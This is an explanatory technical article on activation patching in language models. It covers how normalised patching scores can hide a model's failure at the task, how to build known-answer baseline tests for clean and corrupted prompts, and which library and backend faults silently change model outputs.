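# Checking a language model's baseline behaviour before activation patching and circuit analysis

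## What does a patching experiment assume about the unpatched model?

Activation patching is a method for finding which parts of a neural network produce a particular behaviour. A researcher runs the network on one input and saves some of its intermediate values, then runs it on a slightly different input and replaces the values at one chosen place with the saved ones. If the output shifts towards what the first input gave, that place carried some of the information that distinguishes the two inputs. The method, also called causal tracing or interchange intervention, is part of mechanistic interpretability, in which researchers try to recover the algorithms inside trained networks. They have applied it mostly to language models.

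Activation patching measures a change in behaviour, which can be calculated whether or not the unpatched model has the behaviour being studied. To find out whether it does, a researcher takes a behavioural baseline, a measurement of what the model outputs with no intervention, which the patching results cannot replace.

### The model and the task

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, for coming next. A standard function converts the logits into probabilities. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which keep a vector of numbers, called the residual stream, for each token position. This vector starts as an encoding of the token and its place in the text, and each layer adds to it. The layer's attention heads copy information from earlier positions to later ones, and its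 multilayer perceptron (MLP) processes each position separately. After the last layer, a final matrix turns the residual stream at the last position into the logits for the next token. An activation is any of these intermediate values, such as one head's output, one MLP's output, or the residual stream at one layer and position. GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model still used in much of this literature, has 12 layers with 12 heads each.

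In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The next word should be "Mary", the indirect object, so they called the task indirect object identification (IOI). The rule "give whichever name is not the subject of the last clause" solves the task.

That sentence is the clean prompt, which elicits the behaviour under study. Patching also needs a corrupted prompt, a matched prompt for which the original answer is no longer right. Here, the corrupted prompt is "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to", and the answer is John. The two prompts differ in one token and have the same length, so every position in one has a counterpart in the other. Researchers can also corrupt a prompt by adding random noise to the encoding of the key word. Zhang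 and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, recommend swapping words instead, because the corrupted prompt is then an ordinary sentence and the model's internal mechanisms keep working as usual.

### Three runs and a formula

The procedure, as Zhang and Nanda set it out, takes three runs of the model:

1. Clean run: run the model on the clean prompt and save its activations.
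2. Corrupted run: run the model on the corrupted prompt and record its logits.
3. Patched run: run the model on the corrupted prompt again, and when the computation reaches the chosen component, replace that component's activation with the one from the clean run. Everything after that point computes as normal from the replaced value.

Comparing the runs requires a single number for the model's preference between the names. This is usually the logit difference (LD), the logit of the right answer minus the logit of a chosen wrong answer. Here the LD is logit(Mary) minus logit(John) for all three runs, even on the corrupted prompt, where Mary is the wrong answer. A model that does the task therefore has a positive LD on the clean prompt and a negative one on the corrupted prompt. An LD of 3 means the model gives Mary about 20 times the probability of John (e³ ≈ 20).

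Subtracting one name's logit from the other's cancels any contribution that is equal for both. Some part of the model has to make a name more likely than "the" or "them" at the end of the sentence, but a head that raises every name's logit equally doesn't affect the difference between Mary and John. The corrupted prompt keeps the grammar, the shop and the drink, so patching also misses the components that handle those and detects only components that respond to the changed name.

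The clean-corrupted gap is the LD on the clean prompt minus the LD on the corrupted prompt. Dividing by it gives the normalised patching effect:

normalised patching effect = (patched LD − corrupted LD) / (clean LD − corrupted LD)

Suppose the clean LD is 3, the corrupted LD is −3, and patching some head brings the LD to 1.5. The gap is 6 and the patch raised the LD by 4.5, so the effect is 4.5 / 6 = 0.75. An effect of 0 means the patch recovered nothing, and 1 means it fully recovered the clean LD. Values can fall outside this range because some heads push the LD towards the wrong answer. In TransformerLens' *Transformer Lens Main Demo Notebook*, the introductory example for a software library that many patching studies use, GPT-2 small had a clean LD of 4.276 and a corrupted LD of −2.738 on a near-identical pair of prompts, a gap of about 7.

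Each patched run tests one component, so researchers usually repeat the run for every component of some kind and plot the effects as a heatmap. The TransformerLens notebook does this for the residual stream at the start of each layer and at each token position, which takes roughly 200 patched runs for one pair of prompts. In the early layers, the whole effect is at the position of the second subject (the token that differs between the prompts). Around layers 7 and 8, it moves to the last position, where the model makes its prediction.

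### Denoising, noising and circuits

The runs above put clean activations into the corrupted run to find which activations are sufficient to restore the behaviour. This is called denoising. Noising puts corrupted activations into the clean run to find which ones are necessary to maintain the behaviour. Using the same formula for noising reverses the scale, so a patch that has no effect scores 1 and a patch that fully breaks the behaviour scores 0.

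Noising and denoising can identify different components, as Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) show with a small example in *How to use and interpret activation patching*. Suppose two components, A and B, feed a third, C. If C needs clean input from both (an AND gate), denoising only one does nothing, because the other is still corrupted. Noising either one breaks the behaviour, so noising identifies both. If C needs clean input from only one of them (an OR gate), denoising either one restores the behaviour, but noising either one has no effect, because the other still supplies clean input. GPT-2 small has something like an OR gate in the IOI task. Wang and colleagues found "backup" heads that begin copying the right name to the output only when the researchers knock out the heads that normally do so.

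Researchers usually run these experiments to assemble a circuit, a subset of the model's components and connections that they claim carries out the behaviour. The IOI circuit of Wang and colleagues has 26 attention heads. Heimersheim and Nanda use "circuit" without implying that it is the smallest subset that would do, and they say this usage is common in the literature. Researchers judge a circuit partly by its faithfulness, meaning how closely it reproduces the full model's behaviour when they replace or remove everything outside it. This comparison is of little use if the full model does not have the behaviour.

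### What the formula takes for granted

The formula maps the corrupted logit difference to 0 and the clean logit difference to 1, whatever their values, so the result alone does not show that patching recovered the behaviour.

A patching experiment assumes that the model prefers the right answer on the clean prompt, so that the clean logit difference (LD) is positive. Otherwise, a score of 1 marks the full recovery of a wrong answer. GPT-2 small meets this condition on IOI sentences, where Wang and colleagues measured a mean LD of 3.56, but a researcher cannot count on it for other tasks. When Zhang and Nanda patched the larger GPT-2 XL on 145 pairs of factual prompts ("The Eiffel Tower is in"), the model's accuracy was 49.0%. Accuracy that low is a reason to check the sign of the LD, though it does not prove that the LDs were negative, since a model can rank a third city first and still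 put Paris above Rome.

The preference also has to change on the corrupted prompt, in a way that depends on the corruption. Swapping the second subject should reverse it. Replacing all the names with three unrelated ones, as Wang and colleagues did in much of their work, should bring the LD near zero, because the sentence then mentions neither Mary nor John. A corruption that leaves the preference roughly where it was would undermine the experiment. This happens in practice with random noise. Heimersheim and Nanda report that a model can still recover the correct completion at a noise level slightly below the one in the original factual-recall experiments.

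Finally, a patching experiment assumes that the loaded model has the same weights, tokenization and computation as the model the researcher means to study. This needs checking because interpretability libraries often do not run a model's published code. TransformerLens, for example, reimplements each architecture in its own code so that every model has the same interface. Dumas (2025), in *nnterp*, a paper on a competing tool, points out that such rewriting can introduce subtle differences from the original. A patching result from a faulty copy may be correct for the copy but not for the original model.

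Practitioners know that these conditions matter. TransformerLens' *Exploratory Analysis Demo*, a longer walkthrough of the IOI task, has the reader "verify that the model can actually do the task" right after loading it, before any analysis. In *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) give a sample checklist for auditing patching studies that includes confirming that the corruption measurably changes behaviour and establishing the clean and corrupted baselines before patching. They argue for shared standards because the field has no widely enforced ones, and they offer the checklist as a draft for other researchers to revise.

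### Why a heatmap appears anyway

The patching code doesn't enforce these assumptions. The main TransformerLens notebook prints the clean and corrupted logit differences, so a reader can see that one is well above zero and the other well below. The loop that fills the heatmap then subtracts and divides, and it would do the same with any other pair. The following invented cases all give the same normalised effect.

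| Situation | Clean LD | Corrupted LD | Gap | Patched LD | Normalised effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model does the task | 3 | −3 | 6 | 1.5 | 0.75 |
| The model favours John on both prompts | −1 | −2 | 1 | −1.25 | 0.75 |
| The model favours Mary on both prompts | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2.75 | 0.75 |
| The model picks the wrong name on both prompts | −3 | 3 | −6 | −1.5 | 0.75 |

A researcher would also get the result in the last row if the model worked perfectly but the script swapped the two answer tokens.

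The coincidence follows from the algebra. Adding the same constant to all three LDs doesn't change the normalised score, because the constant cancels in both the numerator and the denominator. Multiplying all three by the same non-zero number, even a negative one, doesn't change it either, because the multiplier cancels in the division. But the constant determines which name the model favours overall, and the multiplier determines how strongly, and in which direction, its preference responds to the changed name. Normalising therefore removes the information that would show whether the model does the task. The formula visibly fails only when the gap in the denominator is exactly zero; a tiny gap gives an unstable ratio that can still be plotted.

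Some of the heatmap's shape is also guaranteed. In the residual-stream sweep, the two runs differ only at the second subject before the first layer, so patching that position turns the corrupted input into the clean one, and the effect is exactly 1. After the last layer the prediction depends only on the final position, so patching there also gives exactly 1. At positions before the second subject the effect is exactly 0, because attention in these models only looks backwards and both runs therefore hold identical values. Nanda makes these observations about the IOI heatmap in *Attribution Patching* and calls them unsurprising. In his view, the informative part is that the information moves to the final position fairly sharply, at layers 7 and 8, without passing through any other token. Any model of this kind with two unequal LDs, including a network with random weights, would produce effects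 of 1 at the second subject in the early layers and at the final position in the late ones, so these effects don't show that the experiment worked.

Random networks have caused trouble for other interpretability methods too. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a study in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner and, using the standard analysis, found regions that seemed to respond to emotion. The paper describes a similar test on a language model with random weights, using 300 sentences from film reviews. Some of the model's activations correlated with whether a review was positive, and a small classifier trained on the activations performed better than one would expect from a network that had learned nothing. This is only indirect evidence about patching, because the test covers correlations and classifiers. For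 causal methods, the paper cites earlier studies that extracted circuits and other causal explanations from random networks. For the normalised heatmap, the algebra above is enough to show the problem without an experiment.

A silent failure is a fault that raises no error and still produces plausible-looking results. Each of the last three rows of the table would be a silent failure if the researcher looked only at the final column.

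### Faults in the behaviour and faults in the intervention

The failures so far are that the model cannot do the task, the corruption does not work, the weights are wrong, or the answer tokens are swapped. These all lie in the model's behaviour or in how the researcher scores it. They exist before any patching, so a behavioural baseline can expose them.

A baseline check is much less useful for finding faults in the intervention. The code may save the activation from the wrong layer, write it to the wrong position, or write nothing, even when the unpatched model scores perfectly on every prompt. Dumas describes a case that affected many experiments. Version 4.54 of Hugging Face's transformers library, the standard source of code for open models, changed what the layers of Llama and Qwen models return. They had returned a tuple (a Python sequence of items) containing the activations, and now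 they returned the activations themselves. Patching code written for the old format would typically take the first item of whatever the layer returned. In the new format, that code selects the activations for the first prompt in the batch. The code is valid in both formats, so it may not produce an error message, and a run without patches would look normal.

A patch can also reach its intended target but mislead because of the damage it does there. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that the model probably gives the wrong answer a high logit on the corrupted prompt, so a patch that damages the model indiscriminately, pushing all tokens towards the same logit, will raise the logit difference. With baselines of 3 and −3, a patch that completely destroyed the computation would leave a logit difference of 0, and the formula would give (0 + 3) / 6 = 0.5. On a heatmap, the component would appear to carry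 half the answer. They recommend checking the two answers' logits separately, because such damage lowers John's logit without specifically raising Mary's.

The two kinds of fault can overlap. TransformerLens intervenes on a model through hooks, small functions attached to the model that can alter an activation as it passes. The TransformerLens notebook warns that hooks are part of the model's state and stay in place until removed. The library normally removes them after each patched run, but a hook can remain if an error interrupts the run. A researcher who then fixes the error and reruns the clean prompt to get a baseline may be measuring a model that is still patched. A strange baseline after a crash may therefore reflect a leftover hook rather than the model's abilities, and the notebook recommends clearing all hooks with `model.reset_hooks()` when such bugs appear.

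## How do you test that the model can do the task?

A known-answer test checks whether the model can do the task. The researcher chooses a fixed set of prompts and settles the right answers before running the unpatched model on them. This takes only one run per prompt, far fewer than a patching sweep. Most of the work is choosing prompts that a model without the ability would get wrong, and a score that would show the failure.

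### Writing the prompts

Every prompt needs a right answer that anyone who understands the task would accept. Indirect object identification (IOI) sentences have one, because only one of the two names makes sense. Factual prompts can have several reasonable continuations. "The Eiffel Tower is in" can be followed by "Paris", "France" or "the", so a model that knows the city can still appear to fail. Rewording the prompt as "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" removes most of the alternatives. Because the logit difference compares two tokens, the researcher should also choose which wrong answer to use before seeing any output.

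Answers should be single tokens where possible, since the logits at the end of a prompt score only the next token. Tokenizers differ, so this needs to be checked for each model. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) did so for *MIB*, a benchmark for comparing interpretability methods on shared models and tasks. They placed every name from their IOI prompts after "I am" and confirmed that all four of their models encode it as one token.

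Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023), in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, gave GPT-2 prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" and looked for two-digit endings above 32. GPT-2's tokenizer splits most such years into two halves but keeps common ones, such as 1700, whole. In ordinary text "17" therefore never precedes a separate "00", so GPT-2 had no chance to learn that ending, and they excluded all single-token years. They also excluded the lowest and highest remaining start year in each century, so that every prompt has at least one right and one wrong ending.

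The last characters of the prompt matter too. *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) studied multiple-choice questions and ended each prompt with "Answer: (". The open bracket made the model put its probability for each letter on one token instead of spreading it over several almost identical ones.

For answers longer than one token, the test needs a scoring rule. Gemma-2 and Qwen-2.5 encode each digit separately, so 91 takes two tokens. Mueller and colleagues let these models generate as many tokens as the right answer has digits and counted only exact matches. Another option is to feed the model each candidate answer and add up the log-probabilities of its tokens, preferably with candidates of similar length, because every extra token lowers the sum. Adding up unnormalised scores instead can favour long or short answers, depending on the signs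 of the scores. In *Steering off Course*, Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025) found this mistake in the published results for DoLa, a method that tries to make models more factual by contrasting their layers. On one measure of truthfulness, DoLa raised Llama 7B from 0.41 to 0.64 with the original scoring, but only to 0.52 with correct scoring.

The prompts also have to be balanced. If Mary is always the right answer, a model that is merely biased towards that name will look as if it can do the task. If the right name always comes first, so will a model that is biased towards the first name. Four versions of the IOI sentence deal with both problems.

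| Prompt | Right answer | Its place in the sentence |
|---|---|---|
| When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to | Mary | first name |
| When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to | Mary | second name |
| When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to | John | second name |
| When John and Mary went to the store, Mary gave a drink to | John | first name |

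A model that always picks Mary gets two of the four right, and so does one that always picks the name that comes first. Mueller and colleagues put the right answer to multiple-choice questions in a random position so that a model can't do well by always picking the same position.

The wording should vary as well, in case the model can do the task in only one kind of sentence. For IOI, Wang and colleagues used 15 templates and Mueller and colleagues used 43. For arithmetic, Mueller and colleagues used six, ranging from "Q: What is 27 plus 64? A:" to the bare sum. Reporting the score for each template separately shows whether most of the errors come from one of them.

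The researcher should state the chance level, which is the score a model would get by guessing. It is 50% for a choice between two names and 25% for four options. With fewer prompts, a score has to be further above chance to show that the model can do the task. GPT-2 small got 30% on 50 of MIB's four-option questions when its answers were restricted to the four options, but guessing would do at least as well about one time in four. Even a perfect score on 50 prompts leaves some doubt, since a model with a true accuracy of 94% would get them all right about one time in twenty.

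### Choosing a score

Suppose that, after "John gave a drink to", the logits are 5 for Mary, 3 for John and 9 for "the", and that these are the only candidates. The LD is 5 − 3 = 2, so Mary is about 7.4 times as likely as John. Converting the logits to probabilities gives:

P(Mary) = e⁵ / (e⁵ + e³ + e⁹) ≈ 148 / (148 + 20 + 8,103) ≈ 0.018

Mary gets about 2%, John about 0.2% and "the" about 98%. Including the rest of the vocabulary could only lower Mary's share. The model clearly prefers Mary to John but will almost never output either name, so patching with the logit difference could still show how it prefers Mary to John, but would not explain how it comes to say "Mary".

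Top-1 accuracy, the share of prompts where the right answer is the model's first choice, counts this prompt as a failure. It is the score closest to what a user would see. However, it misses a preference for the right answer over a wrong one when a common word like "the" ranks above both, and it treats a lead of 0.1 logits the same as a lead of 10. Low top-1 accuracy may only mean that the prompts allow too many sensible continuations.

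Pairwise accuracy is the share of prompts where the right answer outscores the chosen wrong one. It fits the logit difference because it checks that difference's sign, but it ignores the rest of the vocabulary. A model could score 100% while ranking many other tokens above both answers.

The mean LD also measures the size of the preference, which you need for patching, but a few prompts with large LDs can hide many failures. If the LD is 2 on every prompt, the mean is 2, the standard deviation is 0 and the pairwise accuracy is 100%. If it is 7 on half the prompts and −3 on the other half, the mean is still 2, but the standard deviation is 5 and the pairwise accuracy is 50%. But a large standard deviation can be harmless, as when the LDs range from 2 to 12, so it should be read alongside the mean or, better, a histogram.

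The mean and standard deviation of the logit difference (LD) are more useful together when the prompts are balanced, with each name correct equally often. A model that always favours Mary by 4 logits has an LD of 4 on half of a balanced set and −4 on the other half, which gives a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 4. On a set where Mary is always correct, the same model has a mean LD of 4 and a standard deviation of 0, so it appears to do the task very well.

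The probability of the right answer depends on every competing token, so it reveals the 2% in the example. But it doesn't distinguish a model that splits its probability between Mary and John from one that is about to output "the". It also changes little near 100%. With only two candidates, raising the LD from 5 to 10 moves the probability from 99.3% to 99.995%, which is easy to miss on a plot.

All five numbers come from the same logits, so there is little reason to report only one.

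### Baselines from three studies

Wang and colleagues ran GPT-2 small on 100,000 IOI sentences and found a mean LD of 3.56. The model gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one in 99.3% of the sentences (the pairwise accuracy), but the right name's mean probability was only 49%. An LD of 3.56 makes the right name about 35 times as likely as the wrong one, so most of the remaining probability must go to tokens that are neither name.

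Other reported accuracies for the same model on IOI vary widely. Mueller and colleagues report 92% for top-1 accuracy and 100%, after rounding, for pairwise accuracy. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), a study of the prompts that GPT-2 small gets wrong, reports 79.7% and treats roughly 80% as the expected level. These studies use different prompts and, in some cases, different scoring rules. To compare a new run with a published baseline, a researcher has to use the same prompts and scoring rule.

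For the greater-than task, Hanna and colleagues used 10,000 prompts built from 120 nouns and 768 possible start years. Many endings are right for each prompt, so an LD between two tokens would not fit. They used the probability difference instead, which is the total probability of all two-digit endings above the start year minus the total for the rest:

probability difference = Σ p(y > start) − Σ p(y ≤ start)

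GPT-2 small's average difference was 81.7%, with a standard deviation of 19.3%. This is a difference in probability, not an accuracy. Since the totals for valid and invalid endings can add up to at most 100%, valid endings received between 81.7% and about 91% of the probability on average.

A model can get a high probability difference without using the start year. One that always answered "99" would score 100%, because 99 is above every start year in the set. Hanna and colleagues therefore also measured cutoff sharpness, which is the probability of the year just after the start year minus that of the year just before it. A model that always answered "99" would normally score zero on this measure. GPT-2 small scored 6.0%, with a standard deviation of 7.2%. This is low, but the model spreads its probability over many valid years, so no single year gets much of it. They also plotted the model's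 average output for each start year. The probability rises sharply just after the start year and falls 15 to 20 years later, a fall that neither measure would have revealed. It probably reflects how long wars and dynasties tend to last in the training data.

Lieberum and colleagues show how much model size can matter. They tested Chinchilla language models of three sizes on MMLU, a benchmark of roughly 16,000 multiple-choice questions on school and professional subjects. Each prompt began with five solved examples.

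| Chinchilla model | Accuracy scored by letter | Accuracy scored by answer text |
|---|---|---|
| 1B parameters | 25% | 27% |
| 7B parameters | 26% | 32% |
| 70B parameters | 68% | 65% |

The 7B model did slightly better than chance when scored on the text of the answer, but not when it had to give the letter. It seemed to have some of the knowledge but not the ability to match an answer to its label. To check this, the models were given synthetic questions that require no knowledge, only choosing the option that contains a given random token, and only the 70B model beat chance. A patching study of how the 7B model chooses the right letter would have had no behaviour to explain.

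The 68% covers the whole of MMLU with five examples per prompt, whereas the circuit analysis used prompts with no examples, drawn from six subjects on which the model does particularly well. The 68% is therefore not quite the baseline for their patching experiments. A more relevant one is the model's unpatched loss (how little probability it gave the right letter), which they plotted next to the patched result when they later patched 45 attention heads and MLPs together. Similarly, when a sweep uses fewer prompts than the original test, its baseline has to come from the smaller set. Hanna and colleagues, for instance, cut their set from 10,000 prompts to 490 for the patching heatmaps to save computation.

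### Task accuracies in MIB

Mueller and colleagues tested four models on all of their main tasks. They think a mechanistic analysis is only meaningful if the model can generally do the task well on both the original and the corrupted prompts. Besides IOI and arithmetic, the tasks include colour questions with the answer in the prompt ("A box is brown. What color is a box?") and school science questions from the ARC dataset, which has an easy and a challenge set.

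The first figure in each table cell is the model's accuracy when it generates its most likely answer. For single-token answers, this is top-1 accuracy. The second figure, where there is one, is the model's accuracy when only the listed options are compared. For IOI, this is pairwise accuracy. All figures are percentages.

| Model | IOI | Colour questions | Addition | Subtraction | ARC Easy | ARC Challenge |
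|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B | 71 / 100 | 92 / 92 | 96 | 88 | 93 / 93 | 79 / 79 |
| Gemma-2 2B | 83 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 65 | 43 | 79 / 79 | 59 / 60 |
| Qwen-2.5 0.5B | 99 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 37 | 29 | 73 / 73 | 58 / 58 |
| GPT-2 small | 92 / 100 | 6 / 30 | 0 | 10 | 3 / 23 | 3 / 23 |

In *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, a report on an open competition that used the benchmark, Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025) describe the benchmark's rule as using model-task pairs with at least 75% accuracy. For the comparison of circuit-finding methods, this left all four models on IOI, all but GPT-2 small on the colour questions, Gemma and Llama on ARC Easy, and only Llama on ARC Challenge, addition and subtraction. *Slaying the Hydra* (2026), which proposes another circuit-finding method, evaluates it on the same twelve combinations.

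Llama meets the threshold on IOI only if accuracy means ranking the right name above the wrong one. It did this on nearly every prompt, but on 29% of prompts its first choice was neither name. GPT-2 small, with less than a fiftieth of the parameters, had higher top-1 accuracy. Including Llama is reasonable because the circuit comparison uses the logit difference between two answers, and Mueller and colleagues note that ranking accuracy is closer to that measure.

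Gemma on addition is an exception, with a top-1 accuracy of 65%. It appears only in a separate part of the benchmark, which drops the prompts the model gets wrong and tests whether researchers can locate a particular variable inside the model, such as the carried 1 in a sum. The circuit comparison leaves out Gemma and Qwen on arithmetic because they split numbers into digits, although their accuracies would have excluded them anyway.

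The 75% threshold is a convention and doesn't mark any particular change in a model. Qwen missed it on ARC Easy by two percentage points. The public test set has 1,188 questions, which gives a standard error of about 1.3 points, so another sample of similar questions could have put Qwen above the threshold.

### Testing the corrupted prompts

The corrupted prompts need their own test, because a good score on the clean prompts doesn't show that the corruption works. The expected result depends on how the researcher made the corrupted prompts.

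If the corruption makes the other answer right, the corrupted prompts are a second known-answer test, and the LD should be negative on them. In the four balanced IOI sentences above, the first and third form one such pair, and the second and fourth form another.

MIB shows that models can pass on clean prompts and fail on corrupted ones. When Mueller and colleagues replaced the labels A to D in the colour questions with random letters, Qwen's accuracy fell from 100% to 52% and Gemma's from 100% to 70%, while Llama's barely changed. On ARC Easy, the same change lowered Qwen's accuracy from 73% to 26%. Replacing the labels with the numbers 1 to 4 did little harm on the colour questions, so the problem is specific to the random letters. Llama's accuracy on the colour questions fell from 92% to 70% when they changed only the object, for example from salmon to a banana, and kept the answer the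 same. For IOI and arithmetic, they found no difference in accuracy between original prompts and corrupted prompts that had a right answer.

These failures can distort the patching results. If the model picks the wrong letter on the corrupted prompt, its activations may carry that wrong letter. Patching activations from the component that selects the letter into the clean run could then fail to produce the expected answer, and the researcher would wrongly rule that component out.

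Some corrupted prompts have no right answer. In one example from the IOI version that MIB uses for circuits, Nick and John visit a car dealership, and Nick then offers a nail to someone. The corrupted prompt has Bob offer the nail instead, so either Nick or John could receive it. Accuracy is then undefined, and the researcher should check that the LD between the two names is close to zero. This should hold on individual prompts as well as on average, because strong preferences in opposite directions would cancel out in the mean.

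Unusually, Hanna and colleagues' corruption leaves the original answers correct. They replaced the last two digits of the start year with 01, so that every ending from 02 upwards is valid. For a sentence that started with 1732, the endings above 32 are still correct, but so are 02 to 32. The model should now give 02 to 32 more probability, so the probability difference, still scored against 1732, should fall. It need not become negative, and you have to measure it to know how far it falls.

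Noise is harder to check because it doesn't replace the old answer with a new one. If the noise added to "Eiffel Tower" is too weak, the altered encoding may still be close enough to the original for the model to recognise the landmark, which is presumably what happened in the case that Heimersheim and Nanda report. Suppose the LD between Paris and Rome is 4 without noise and 3 with it. The positive LD means the model still favours Paris in the corrupted run, so patching can only show what restores the lost point of LD.

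To test noise, you can run each prompt with several random draws and record the right answer's probability and how often it still comes out ahead. Several draws are needed because some may leave more of the information intact than others. Reading the model's top few tokens also helps, because very strong noise can break the sentence so badly that the model outputs nonsense and gives both cities similarly low logits. The logit difference would then be near zero, just as it would be if the noise had removed only the landmark's name.

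Two corruptions can both pass these checks and still test different things. Mueller and colleagues point out that the corrupted prompt largely defines the task. For example, if it replaces one of the IOI names with a random name, the experiment studies how the model picks the right name over a random one, rather than how it comes to produce a name at all.

### Repeating the test on each new model

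The test is worth rerunning when the model changes, because one model's score may not predict another's. In the MIB table, GPT-2 small scores 92% on IOI, but Llama scores 71%. Size isn't a safe guide either. Chinchilla 7B couldn't match answers to letters, whereas Qwen-2.5, with 0.5B parameters, got all 50 colour questions right. Lieberum and colleagues suggest that multiple-choice questions were probably rare in Chinchilla's training data and that the skill isn't especially hard for a network to learn, which could explain such a contrast, although the two tests differ.

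Da Silva and colleagues found that the effects of interventions also vary between models. They tested three methods for steering a model's output by changing either its internal computation or how it derives a prediction from its layers. They used up to 36 models from 14 families, with 1.5B to 70B parameters, while the original studies had used only a handful.

Two of the methods build on activation patching. Both start with prompts that contain worked examples of a task, such as words followed by their antonyms, and compress the examples into a vector. A function vector is the sum of the average outputs of selected attention heads, and the researcher adds it to the residual stream while the model processes a new word without examples. A task vector is the residual stream from one layer, and the researcher uses it to replace the residual stream at the same layer in the new prompt. If the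 method works, the model gives the new word's antonym as though the prompt contained the examples.

Da Silva and colleagues plotted the steered accuracy next to the unpatched model's accuracy with no examples and with five. Accuracy with no examples shows what the model can do without help, and comparing it with the five-example accuracy shows whether examples help. If the accuracy with five examples is also poor, the vector's failure isn't evidence against the method, because the model had little ability to transfer. Across 11 tasks, including translation and naming capitals, the results varied greatly between model families and sizes. For example, task vectors that worked in GPT-J 6B were unreliable in Pythia 6.9B, a model of similar size.

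The third method, DoLa, shows what happens without the baseline. These are three of the models' accuracies on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions:

| Model | Without DoLa | With DoLa |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 7B | 0.26 | 0.32 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| Qwen 2 72B | 0.44 | 0.39 |

DoLa made Qwen worse, though someone who saw only the last column would conclude that it works best on Qwen. Da Silva and colleagues tuned DoLa's settings separately for each model, so poor settings probably don't explain the decline.

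This study is about steering, so it is only indirect evidence about circuits. It suggests that a new model may pass the known-answer test but do the task differently from the old one, so the researcher has to rerun the patching rather than carry over the old result. Before that, they have to rebuild the test for the new tokenizer, because an answer that was one token in Llama, such as 91, may be two in Qwen.

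## Which set-up faults change the model's behaviour without an error message?

A model that fails the known-answer test may be unable to do the task, or the researcher may have loaded or prompted it wrongly. In *MPS (Apple Silicon) backend produces silently incorrect model outputs*, the GitHub user pbalogh reported an example with the Mary and John sentence. On a Mac's CPU, GPT-2 small gave Mary a probability of 67.7%, and the logit difference (LD) was 3.36. On the graphics processor, used through PyTorch's MPS backend, Mary's probability rounded to zero, the LD was −0.99 and the top prediction was "the". PyTorch, which carries out the model's calculations, raised no error or warning, and pbalogh had run about 100 patching experiments before noticing.

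This comes from one user's report, in which the user attributes the fault to PyTorch rather than TransformerLens. The TransformerLens developers have since added a warning that cites the report. The warning appears in *Coverage for transformer_lens/HookedTransformer.py* (2026), an annotated copy of their code.

One sentence with a known answer is enough to expose a fault this large. To find where the fault is, the researcher can compare the model with a reference implementation, which is the model's standard published code, usually from Hugging Face's transformers library.

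### Rewriting a model or wrapping it

Until version 3, TransformerLens rewrote model architectures to fit a single implementation, HookedTransformer, so that code written for GPT-2's attention heads also worked on Llama's. In the release announcement, *TransformerLens 3.0*, the library's maintainer calls any departure from the Hugging Face version "a latent source of bugs" (Larson, 2026).

NNsight, a competing library, runs the Hugging Face code and lets the researcher read and change activations inside it. This preserves the original behaviour, but also the inconsistencies between models. For example, Dumas points out that the layers are at `model.transformer.h` in GPT-2 and at `model.model.layers` in Llama. Changes to the Hugging Face code, such as those in version 4.54, also directly affect the researcher's experiments.

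TransformerLens 3, released in April 2026, switched to wrapping. Its new class, TransformerBridge, runs the Hugging Face code and uses an adapter for each architecture to give the parts uniform names. The old class will keep working until the next major version, and some tools depend on it, including CircuitKIT, a circuit-analysis library presented in *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, 2026). Anyone still using the old class has more reason to check it, because the developers have suspended its acceptance tests, leaving changes to its internals "essentially untested at the acceptance level" (TransformerLens, *Contributing*).

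The comparison is still necessary after wrapping, because an adapter can contain mistakes too. TransformerLens' *Debugging Numerical Divergence* is a guide to finding them. Wrapping also doesn't protect against a faulty backend, since the original code relies on PyTorch as well.

### Why weight processing should not change the probabilities

HookedTransformer modifies a model's weights on loading to make them easier to interpret. TransformerBridge keeps the original weights unless the researcher calls `enable_compatibility_mode()`. The two classes can therefore give different logits and activations for the same prompt without either being wrong, but the probabilities should still match.

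One modification folds the normalisation weights into the next layer. Before each attention or MLP layer, GPT-2 applies LayerNorm to the residual stream. LayerNorm subtracts the vector's mean and divides by its standard deviation to give a vector z, then multiplies each entry by a learned weight w and adds a learned bias b. The next layer multiplies the result by a matrix W and adds its own bias c. This can be rearranged:

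(z ⊙ w + b)W + c = z(diag(w)W) + (bW + c)

Here ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication, and diag(w) is a matrix with w on its diagonal. The right-hand side is a LayerNorm without learned weights, followed by a layer with new weights. Both sides give the same output for every z.

HookedTransformer also centres the weights that write to the residual stream, which removes the mean of what they write. This doesn't change the model's output, because LayerNorm subtracts the mean before any layer reads the stream.

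Finally, it centres the output matrix, which shifts every logit at a position by the same number, k. The shift cancels when a softmax turns the logits into probabilities:

e^(logit − k) / Σ e^(logit − k) = e^logit / Σ e^logit

For example, the earlier logits of 5 for Mary, 3 for John and 9 for "the" have a mean of 5.67, so centring changes them to −0.67, −2.67 and 3.33. Mary's probability is still 1.8%, and the LD is still 2.

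These arguments don't hold for some architectures. Gemma 2 applies a softcap, which limits the size of each logit by replacing it with cap × tanh(logit / cap). With a cap of 30, logits of 20 and 10 become 17.5 and 9.6, a difference of 7.8. If centring first lowered both logits by 15, they would become 5.0 and −5.0, a difference of 9.9. TransformerLens therefore does not centre the output matrix of a softcapped model, and it prints a warning. It also skips folding and the centring of writing weights for OLMo 2, which normalises after each layer instead of before it. Many newer models use RMSNorm, which doesn't subtract the mean, so centring their writing weights would change the output.

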